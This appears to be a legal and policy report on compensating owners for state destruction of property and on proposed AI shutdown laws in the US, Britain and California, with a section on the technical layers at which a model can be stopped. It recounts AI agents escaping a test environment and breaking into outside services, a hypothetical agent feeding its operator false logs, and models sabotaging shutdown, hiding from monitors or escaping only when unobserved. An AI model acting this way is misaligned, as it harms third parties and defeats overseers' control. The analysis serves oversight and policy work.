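Britain's best-known case had almost the same facts as *Caltex* but the opposite result. In March 1942, British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The company sued, and in *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (decided in 1964 and reported in 1965), the House of Lords ruled 3–2 in its favour. The majority accepted that the Crown could lawfully destroy property under the royal prerogative, the powers that government holds without a statute. But they held that the Crown had to pay for it, because the public had benefited from the destruction and should bear the cost. This duty did not cover damage done in the fighting itself.

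The company never got the money, because Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation for such wartime destruction, past and future. American owners have a narrower right to compensation, but it is more secure because Congress could not abolish a valid Fifth Amendment claim by statute.

The 1965 Act covers only war, so the Lords' rule should still apply if ministers used the prerogative to destroy an AI system in peacetime. Ministers would be more likely to use the Civil Contingencies Act, which lets them make regulations that refuse compensation. The owner's remaining protection would be the European Convention on Human Rights.

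### The fair balance test

Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of property, including intellectual property. Any interference must be lawful, serve the public interest and strike a fair balance between the public's needs and the owner's rights. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), Stockholm had kept two properties under threat of compulsory purchase for 23 and 8 years, and prohibited building on them for even longer. The European Court of Human Rights found that the owners had carried an excessive burden, although the city never took the land.

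Compensation matters most when the state deprives someone of property altogether. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate. When a state only controls how an owner uses property, the lack of compensation is one factor among several in deciding whether the measure is proportionate. A shutdown order would probably count as control. In 1998 the European Commission of Human Rights rejected a complaint from British firms that cut meat from cattle heads, which the government had banned because of mad cow disease. Those firms lost their whole business, so a developer that lost a few weeks' sales would struggle to win compensation.

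A court that considers balance can still object to the breadth of a justified order, and could ask whether officials might have blocked one dangerous capability instead of the whole model. The Convention also gives some protection against a law like the War Damage Act. In *Pressos Compania Naviera v. Belgium* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Belgium for cancelling shipowners' existing claims over collisions they blamed on negligent pilots.

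### Claims by foreign investors

A foreign owner may also have a claim under an investment treaty. Many of these treaties promise compensation for expropriation and let the investor take the state to international arbitration itself. This is an advantage over the 1969 convention on ships, under which an owner may depend on its government to start the case. Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia, could use a 2001 treaty between China and the Netherlands.

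Tribunals generally don't require states to pay compensation for genuine public health or safety measures. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), a tobacco company lost its challenge to strict rules on cigarette packets and had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. But tribunals check whether the danger justified the measure. In 1998, Mexico refused to renew a Spanish company's hazardous-waste permit, largely because of local opposition. The tribunal in *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) found no serious emergency and awarded the company $5.5 million.

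*CC/Devas v. India* (2016) may be the most useful ruling for an AI shutdown order that was broader than security required. India had cancelled a deal giving a satellite venture access to radio spectrum, partly because its armed forces needed the frequencies. The tribunal found that security needs justified taking 60 per cent of the spectrum, and held India liable for expropriating the rest. A tribunal could divide an AI shutdown similarly if only part of the order addressed a real threat.

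But these treaties leave large gaps. Anthropic can't use one against its own government. The United States has no investment treaty with Britain or China, so Z.ai, a Chinese company, couldn't use one against an American order either.

### When officials were wrong

Police in South Bend, Indiana, fired 30 tear gas canisters into Amy Hadley's house because they thought a fugitive had used its internet connection, though he had never been there. They did at least $16,000 of damage, and the Seventh Circuit denied her compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Officials pursuing AI agents could easily make a similar mistake, since agents can work through other people's machines and leave misleading network addresses.

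Older American cases were less forgiving of mistakes. In *Miller v. Horton* (1891), town health officials in Massachusetts had killed a horse because they thought it had glanders, a contagious disease. It didn't, and the court made them pay. *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (1847) concerned buildings that New York's mayor had blown up to stop a fire. The New Jersey court held that ordinary citizens destroyed property at their own risk if they misjudged the need, but that a legislature could make designated officials' judgment conclusive. An AI statute could therefore specify in advance whether courts can second-guess an official's judgment that a shutdown was necessary.

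Without such a statute, the position is unsettled. When *TrinCo* returned to the trial court, the government argued that a judge should ask what was reasonable given the information available at the time, while the owners argued that burning their timber had to have been the only feasible option. The court refused to rule for either side without a trial, according to Midpage's summary of the 2017 decision. The words "actual emergency" favour owners, because a danger that never existed was not actual. If officials wiped a company's servers after reading forged logs, the company could recover the servers' value on that reading, even if everyone had acted sensibly, but would get nothing on the government's reading.

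An order can also rest on correct facts but lack legal authority. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a federal agency stopped landlords from evicting tenants, and the Supreme Court blocked the order in 2021 because the agency had probably exceeded its powers. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit still let landlords pursue a takings claim. The government also banned bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster, and gave owners 90 days to surrender or destroy them. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that the ban had no legal basis, but the Court of Federal Claims dismissed one takings suit in May 2025, treating the ban as an exercise of the police power. A developer seeking compensation would argue that its case resembles the landlords', while the government would compare the developer's system to bump stocks.

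If the takings claim fails, the company must overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has consented to takings claims through the Tucker Act and to many negligence claims through the Federal Tort Claims Act. But the second law excludes claims over decisions that involve policy judgment, even if officials abused their discretion, and claims for damage caused by a quarantine. Nobody has tested whether isolating an AI system counts as a quarantine, but government lawyers would surely argue that it does. A company probably couldn't recover for a cabinet secretary's careless decision to order the shutdown, though it might if a technician carelessly wiped the wrong server.

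Owners are even less likely to be paid when the state intervenes abroad. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a Sudanese medicine factory that the US government linked to chemical weapons. The owner denied the link and sued for $50 million. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit refused to review the president's decision. A foreign company could face the same refusal if the American military mistook the company's servers for an enemy's and wiped them.

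### Should the state pay?

The fairness argument for compensation is that a few owners should not bear the whole cost of protecting everybody else. It is strongest for people like Amy Hadley or a data centre's tenants, who did nothing to cause the danger and whose insurance may exclude damage done by the government. The best reply is that a developer chose to build the system, earned money from it and could have made it safer, so compensating it would make taxpayers insure its risks. That reply succeeds against a developer that lost control of its model, but it doesn't apply to the tenants.

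Compensation might also restrain officials, because an agency that expects to pay has a reason to look for a narrower measure. An agency fighting a wildfire, for example, might burn its own trees instead of a private owner's. But federal agencies often don't bear the cost, because a general Treasury fund pays most court awards against the government. The restraint would be stronger if the money came out of the agency's own budget.

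Opponents of compensation argue that nobody has a right to endanger other people, so a state that stops the danger takes nothing the owner was entitled to keep. They add that officials may hesitate to act if the state has to pay for it. Nossaman's *Sometimes a Taking is Not a "Taking"*, a law firm's commentary on *TrinCo*, raises the possibility that officials would let a fire burn to avoid liability. American judges used to tell a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the lord mayor refused to pull down forty wooden houses because he was afraid of being sued, and half the city burned.

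But the lord mayor was afraid of having to pay personally, and a public fund would remove that fear. The claim that the owner has lost nothing it was entitled to also depends on the danger being real. If officials shut down a harmless system by mistake, they prevent no harm and the owner still loses its property.

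## What would the proposed AI shutdown laws do?

The leading bills in Congress would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop or restrict a dangerous AI model, a power that no federal statute gives anyone today. They differ mainly on when the secretary may act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an incident to have already happened, while the FRONTIER Act would allow an order once there is an imminent risk of catastrophe. Neither bill seems to provide money for a company that has to switch off its model, or for its customers.

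Congress has passed none of these bills. In September, senators expected no movement on the AI proposals before them, including Republican John Kennedy's planned kill-switch bill, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and could fix the wording when they do.

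### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office published a sponsor's draft dated 13 July. The introduced bill has the same coverage thresholds, reporting deadline, kinds of incident and maximum fine as the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

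The draft was written before OpenAI or Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in by OpenAI's models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the break-in as a reason to pass the bill. However, the draft does not fit the incident well.

A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

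The draft would clearly cover OpenAI and Anthropic, and it might also cover the large cloud companies that sell access to their models. But it doesn't make clear whether the revenue has to come from the model that causes trouble. If it does, Anthropic's Fable 5 would not have been covered in June 2026, because it had earned nothing in 2025. OpenAI's internal prototype would not have been covered in July either, because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone. If the revenue from all of a company's large models counts together, both would have been covered. The second reading makes more sense, since people know least about how a new model will behave, but the sponsors should write it into the bill.

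The thresholds also leave out most companies whose machines a runaway agent might use. Under the proposed laws, officials could not have ordered the small Modal customer in July to close the base that OpenAI's agents had set up on its service.

Models with published weights are even harder to shut down. Critics of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill from 2024, argued that a duty to keep a shutdown switch would discourage companies from publishing weights, because a company can't switch off copies that other people run. The federal draft gives them some reason to worry, because it requires a covered company to be able to "shut down such technology" and doesn't limit this to copies the company runs. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how a developer makes its weights available, but the draft doesn't specify whether publishing them should lead to lighter or heavier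 duties.

SB 1047 dealt with this objection by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control, and Congress could do the same. That would remove the unfair burden on developers, but the danger from other copies would remain. If a mid-sized business lost control of its own copy of GLM-5.2, the Secretary could not send the business an order, because it would not have earned $500 million from the model.

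### What the companies would have to build

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running a model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

Under the draft, the Secretary must also consider requiring milder tools, including slowing the model down, disabling one capability, and moving the customers who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These tools are the most useful part of the draft, because a company that had them would have had more choices than Anthropic did in June. But the Secretary only has to consider them, so the final rules might require nothing more than an off switch.

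The milder tools can be used when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". So even if a company had a working switch and officials had good evidence that an incident was coming, nobody could yet order the company to use it.

### Four kinds of incident

Any of these events would allow an order, if it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

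- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

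Only the second kind requires any harm, and the fourth is very broad. One of the draft's examples is a system that alters its operating rules without permission. If a coding agent edits a settings file so that it can finish a job without asking for approval, and the programmer reverses the change a minute later, that appears to be a covered incident even though no harm was done. The problem with the third kind is that officials would have to prove what a model intended, or at least that it was hiding something rather than failing to report it.

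Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who may use a kill switch, what it turns off and when its use is justified. The first criticism does not apply to Lieu's draft, which names the official, but the other two do. The draft never defines "shut down", so it is unclear whether a company must stop only the model that users can access or every internal copy as well. Its loss-of-control trigger could also cover a trivial fault.

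The best defence of a low trigger is that the Secretary may order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. An agent that edited a settings file could hardly justify taking a model away from millions of people. A low trigger also lets officials respond to an early warning with a small measure instead of waiting for ten deaths. But a court would normally check proportionality only after the model had gone offline. The statute would be safer if it allowed a complete shutdown only when there is a danger of serious harm.

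### Would the July break-in have counted?

The incident probably would have qualified, but OpenAI would have had a respectable argument that it didn't. The economic damage was almost certainly too small, since the highest published estimate of OpenAI's spending on tracing its agents was $15 million. Officials would have had to rely on loss of control. They could have argued that OpenAI never intended its models to break into another company, and that the models had got around the limits on their internet access.

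OpenAI could have replied that the whole episode was structured testing, in which the models pursued their assigned goal of passing a hacking test by means the company had not expected.

The government would answer that an exercise no longer counts as a test once it reaches someone else's computers. The draft supports this by defining red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and DW describes the model as having escaped its testing environment. The purpose of the exclusion also supports this answer. Researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to learn about it, and they would do less of this if every success allowed the government to shut them down. That reason doesn't apply once the agents are inside someone else's database. Still, the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could spend valuable hours arguing about what it covers.

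Even on the government's reading, the power would not have stopped the attack. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, the models were still in the test, so the exclusion applied. By the time OpenAI understood what had happened, the attack was over. An order could then have prevented a repeat, for example by making OpenAI suspend similar tests until it had fixed the environment. The sponsors could make the power more useful by letting the Secretary act when a model is about to escape from a test.

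If the draft had been law in June, its exclusion would probably have prevented Homeland Security from issuing an order against Anthropic, because the government acted on a report by researchers who were testing Fable 5's safeguards. But the draft doesn't repeal any existing power, so the Commerce Department could still have sent its export-control letter.

### Seven days before the first answer

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of what the system did), tell operators and users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Homeland Security would check the company's compliance, sending inspectors to the site if necessary. The draft doesn't let those inspectors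 operate the system, so it creates no power of direct intervention or takeover.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore wait seven days for its request to be decided. If the model earned $10 million a day, the company would lose $70 million in that time. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft doesn't prevent it from doing so immediately and asking the judges to suspend the order, but it sets no deadline for them to rule.

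The draft doesn't specify when an order ends or require officials to review it when they learn more. It should require that review, because it lets officials act on incomplete information.

A government could use the power against a company it dislikes. In August a federal judge found that the Trump administration had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Under the draft, a member of that administration's cabinet would decide whether an incident had happened, and would then rule on the company's request for reconsideration. The measures available after an incident also include cutting off accounts that the Secretary has identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service, which could let an official single out particular customers.

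Supporters can answer that officials already have cruder tools. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, reports that Lieu and three other members of Congress questioned the June directive, asking the Commerce Department about its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process. Lieu's draft is better on some of these points because it requires the Secretary to identify an incident and explain the order to Congress. But it adds a new power without limiting the old ones, so a hostile administration could choose whichever was easier to use. The draft also exempts companies' submissions from public-records laws, which protects trade secrets but makes abuse harder to detect.

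### A fine with a large loophole

The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for violating an order and up to $2 million a day for violating the rest of the section. Before imposing a fine, the Secretary must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider its culpability and its efforts to comply. The larger fine could reach $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from one model could in theory pay it and keep the model running. But the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would openly defy a judge.

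The more serious weakness is a clause that excuses any "technical defect" a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. The clause applies to the whole section, apparently including emergency orders. If the Secretary orders a shutdown and the company presses the switch, but the model keeps running because nobody had tested the switch properly, the company may not have violated anything as long as it repairs the switch within 30 days. This grace period is reasonable for faults found in a drill, but Congress should not extend it to faults found in an emergency.

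### No rule on who pays

The sponsor's draft does not address compensation or the recovery of response costs, so existing law would determine who bears the losses. The company would bear its own shutdown losses, since a takings claim over a temporary order would usually fail. If the appeals court eventually found the order unlawful, the company could restart its model but would probably receive nothing for its lost sales.

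Customers would have to rely on their contracts if a system were shut down. TechRepublic reports that the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses. The draft requires notice to users, but this may not help much, since the company would probably be shutting the system down at the same time. The draft also does not protect a company that obeys an order from liability, as the Defense Production Act and Australia's infrastructure law both do. A hospital that lost its diagnostic software could sue the developer for breach of contract, and the developer would have to argue that it had no choice.

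The people the model had harmed would gain nothing directly. Fines would go to the Treasury unless the statute said otherwise, so ten days of defiance could cost a company $200 million without any of it reaching the victims or whoever had cleaned up after the model. Hugging Face would still have had to pay its own bill, though it could have sued.

### The FRONTIER Act: acting on a risk

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint proposal by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes an emergency power that would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model before any harm had happened. Because it includes internal use, the power would clearly cover a prototype that nobody outside the company had seen. It would apply to anyone who had trained,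 or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue.

The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model escaping the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

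Officials might have struggled to meet this test in July. The agents carried out a cyberattack, and tampering with the models and datasets that Hugging Face supplies to many other companies could have done enormous damage. But the Secretary would have had to show that such damage was a material risk at the time, and there was no evidence that the agents had tampered with anything public.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, observes that the bill makes companies report every escape but reserves its strongest powers for catastrophic risk. The post also warns that a company can have fewer escapes to report by training a model that doesn't try to escape, or one that tries only when nobody is watching. The July bill partly addresses this by requiring reports of deception that occurs outside a designed evaluation and materially increases catastrophic risk.

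The threshold is too high for an emergency power. It also depends too much on how bad the outcome could be, and addresses how likely it is only with the vague word "material". A model with a 2 per cent chance of killing 500 people (10 expected deaths) might qualify, while one almost certain to kill 40 would not. Separate thefts from 40 banks would not qualify either, even if they totalled $1 billion, because the damage has to come from one incident. A high threshold makes abuse harder, which is presumably its purpose, but a time limit and a quick hearing can do that without preventing officials from acting on smaller disasters.

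Under the July bill, a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Each order must state what the company has to do to get it lifted. The Secretary has to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the company can then go to the federal district court in Washington. These safeguards are much better than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would leave the company to persuade the official who had just ordered the shutdown.

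The July bill would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a large model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That partly addresses the concern about political abuse, but the Commerce Department could still cite another ground and continue as before, because its June restriction was formally on foreign access.

The bill sets penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and allows criminal charges for wilful violations. The official summary mentions no payment to anyone. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. A developer losing $10 million a day would lose $1.35 billion in that time, more than the property damage needed to trigger the order.

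Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the new version still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risk.

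### Inspectors and licences

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer go further in a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the draft the only bipartisan bill of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

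The evaluators might matter more than the emergency power. A government expert at OpenAI on 27 June could have seen the alert that the company's staff decided to tolerate, though the expert might have made the same mistake. Still, an official who already knows the system is more likely to give a sensible order than one who first reads about it in a company's disclosure.

The sponsors describe the shutdown power as "targeted emergency authority" for a "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. That wording sets no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover a threat to one hospital and, without a definition, much less serious threats. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and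 colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. During those 18 months, the Secretary could also stop a model but would have few of the evaluations needed to decide whether to do so.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these federal proposals with a reported rule on paying victims. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would have had a strong claim, because OpenAI plainly did not intend the attack. The rule covers harm the model causes, and perhaps a victim's response costs. It would not help a developer whose model the government stopped by mistake, or a clinic that lost its scheduling software in a shutdown.

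Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, so Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing system that would formalise the administration's present approach. Licensing avoids many of the losses a shutdown would cause, because nobody depends on an unreleased model. The developer loses time, but no hospital has a service taken away. But a system that controls releases can easily miss an accident that happens before release, which is when OpenAI's models escaped. Private verification organisations, not government staff, would carry out the checks under both MONITOR and FRONTIER.

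### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

Anthropic has also written a bill. On 16 October, Politico published a leaked draft that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Its main provision would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*).

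Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's proposed bill is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. This may be because the bill would effectively leave Commerce as the only agency able to stop a model, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. If Commerce could then act only by proving to a judge that a catastrophe is imminent, officials would lose the informal pressure and quick letters they use today.

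Anthropic has an interest in that result because it was subject to both the June directive and the Pentagon's blacklisting. But that experience also supports its argument, since one federal judge thought officials got the Pentagon dispute badly wrong. An independent decision before the order would have prevented the damage, instead of declaring the order unlawful six months later.

Going to court first need not be slow either, because a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. The government would have more difficulty proving what the statute requires. Early in an emergency, officials might know that a model was behaving strangely inside a hospital network but not whether 50 people could die, and a judge who applied the statute faithfully would have to deny their request.

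A better arrangement would let an official act first and put the case before a judge within a few days. The advocacy group ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) suggests something close to this. Government would normally rely on published safety standards, but could intervene against an imminent threat that the standards had not kept up with, "subject to prompt judicial review". If "prompt" meant 72 hours, a developer earning $10 million a day would lose at most $30 million before a judge reviewed the order. That is less than half of what it could lose under the AI Kill Switch Act while waiting for the Secretary's reply.

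### California and the states

California came close to a shutdown law two years before Congress took up the subject. SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024, would have barred developers from starting to train a large model until they could carry out a "full shutdown". It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Data centres that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have needed a way to cut off their customers' use of it. The bill would therefore have covered an internal prototype like OpenAI's, and its host, from the start.

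Under SB 1047, only a court could have ordered a shutdown, at the attorney general's request. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a risky setting. The first objection applies equally to the federal bills. It is a good reason to cover other models too, such as those that control a power grid, but a weak reason to exempt the largest ones.

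The bills California lawmakers proposed on 7 December would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A standing power to shut down a private company's model needs a statute, so Newsom's September 2026 executive order on AI and the recommendations of 18 November could not create that power by themselves.

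Whether such a law would survive depends partly on the federal government. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators discussed a draft in September that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place. A developer could then face a federal order to keep a hospital model running in a restricted form and a state order to switch it off, so a federal statute should at least specify which order to follow during an emergency.

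| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Permitted act | Review | Penalty | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, sponsor's draft | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary | Any proportionate order, including a shutdown | The same secretary; then the appeals court in Washington | Up to $20 million a day | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use for 45 or 90 days | Expedited hearing; then federal courts in Washington | Up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal charges if wilful | Nobody, according to the official summary |
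| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | "Serious and immediate danger" | Commerce secretary | Halt a model or block its release | "Due process", in the sponsors' words | Civil penalties | Third parties, by the developer |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Judge, if Commerce asks | Block a release | The judge decides first | Contempt of court | Nobody, as reported |
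| California's SB 1047, vetoed | Violation of the bill's safety duties | Judge, if the attorney general asks | Court order against the developer | The judge decides first | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, or 30 per cent for a repeat | The state, if it won damages |

### Britain, and models that run abroad

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel led a failed attempt to add an AI shutdown power to the government's cyber security bill. The government rejected the idea in September 2026. A separate power would arguably add little, because ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act in a catastrophe.

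It would help more with a smaller emergency. If an agent were spreading through the booking systems of a few hospitals, ministers might well hesitate to make emergency regulations. The cyber bill would let them direct the data centre, but not necessarily the developer. A narrow power to give the developer an order, with an expiry date and oversight by a judge, would let ministers act without declaring a national emergency.

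The proposed British law would not solve Britain's main problem, which is that many of the models its people use run abroad. A minister could order a British company to stop using an American model, and could perhaps block access from Britain, but could not shut down a server in Virginia. If a model running there were attacking British hospitals, cutting off British customers would penalise people who had no part in the attack.

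American officials face the same objection in a different form. Opponents of shutdown laws argue that stopping an American model is pointless when people can download a similar one from China. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If officials fear that criminals will use a model to find software flaws, an order does little good when other models can find the same flaws, as Anthropic said in June. But if a particular agent is breaking into banks, stopping it ends the attack, even if somebody in Beijing could run another one. An official should therefore have to explain what an order would achieve while comparable models remain available, but none of the American triggers clearly requires that.

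## Could a shutdown order be carried out in time?

A shutdown order would probably work in time if the company receiving it runs the dangerous model on machines it controls. OpenAI can now halt any of its research jobs within 35 seconds of deciding to. An order would be much less likely to work in time if a customer or a stranger runs the model, because officials would first have to find the machine and whoever controls it. Cutting off the electricity would be slow in the United States and might not stop the model.

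### Five places to stop a model

An AI system can be stopped at any of five layers, and a different company may control each one.

| Layer | Who controls it | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts | The developer, or a cloud company that sells access | Suspend one account | Suspend every account |
| The served model | Whoever runs that copy | Halt one job | Stop all answers |
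| The host's machines | The cloud company or data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the building |
| Network links | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre operator | Block one address | Cut every line into the building |
| Electrical supply | The utility or grid operator | Disconnect one building | Disconnect a whole area |

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for the party with technical control at a given level. That party may not be the technology's developer or owner.

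The best layer at which to intervene depends on the danger. If a criminal is using a commercial model to write malicious software, the developer can suspend the account without affecting other customers. Suspending an account would not have been enough in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents had got into accounts on four outside services. The best place to stop them was the model itself. An agent needs its model for every decision, so stopping the model would have stopped them all, including those working through the Modal customer's machine. Any ordinary programs the agents had left behind would have kept running until somebody removed them.

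A host can act without the developer's help, but it may not know what its customers' software is doing, so officials would have to tell it which machines to disconnect. Isolating a building from the internet is harder because officials would have to reach every company with a line into it, and a single missed line could leave the model connected.

### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, set out six steps for stopping an AI system that has escaped control, with the most disruptive last:

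1. The developer or the company using the model detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system and cancels its passwords and other credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The government forces carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator to cut the network links.
6. A utility, grid operator or government agency cuts off the electricity.

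The report concentrates on a middle-range emergency because officials facing a threat to civilisation might ignore the legal obstacles. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

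The first three steps fail in this example because the firm doesn't see the problem, nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials, and the developer has no control over the firm's copy. That leaves the data centre's operator. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the operator won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop".

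The example is convincing about the developer but less so about the operator. Few operators would want to keep serving an agent that was attacking hospitals once officials showed them the evidence. An operator might still wait for a court order, because other tenants could sue it for cutting them off. A statute could remove much of that delay by protecting operators that obey in good faith from such suits, as Australia's infrastructure law does.

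Backup power is the main physical weakness of the sixth step. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In northern Virginia, large groups of data centres have switched to backup at least three times since July 2024:

- On 10 July 2024 about 70 data centres left the grid, according to Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*. Most of the load stayed off for hours, because equipment inside the data centres held them on backup until somebody reconnected them by hand (Power Magazine).
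- On 17 February 2025 about 40 data centres switched over after a high-voltage line malfunctioned. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.
- On 22 July 2026 a line fault moved about 3,800 megawatts to backup. Wharton (2026), an engineering manager at the regional grid operator PJM, called it the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. The two earlier events had involved about 1,500 megawatts each, according to Utility Dive.

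The owners of these data centres had installed the equipment to keep them running through this kind of fault, and it worked, but nobody was trying to shut them down. The government also relies on this equipment. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators to leave more grid power for households (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

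Cutting a data centre's grid supply would not stop a model until somebody also turned off the backup generators or their fuel ran out. An operator willing to turn off the generators could turn off the computers instead, so cutting the grid supply is useful mainly when nobody at the data centre will cooperate. The generators are also most likely to stay on in that situation.

The report acknowledges that its argument assumes an agent that cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else. If the agent can move to other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work even with perfect legal authority.

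### Thirty-five seconds after the decision

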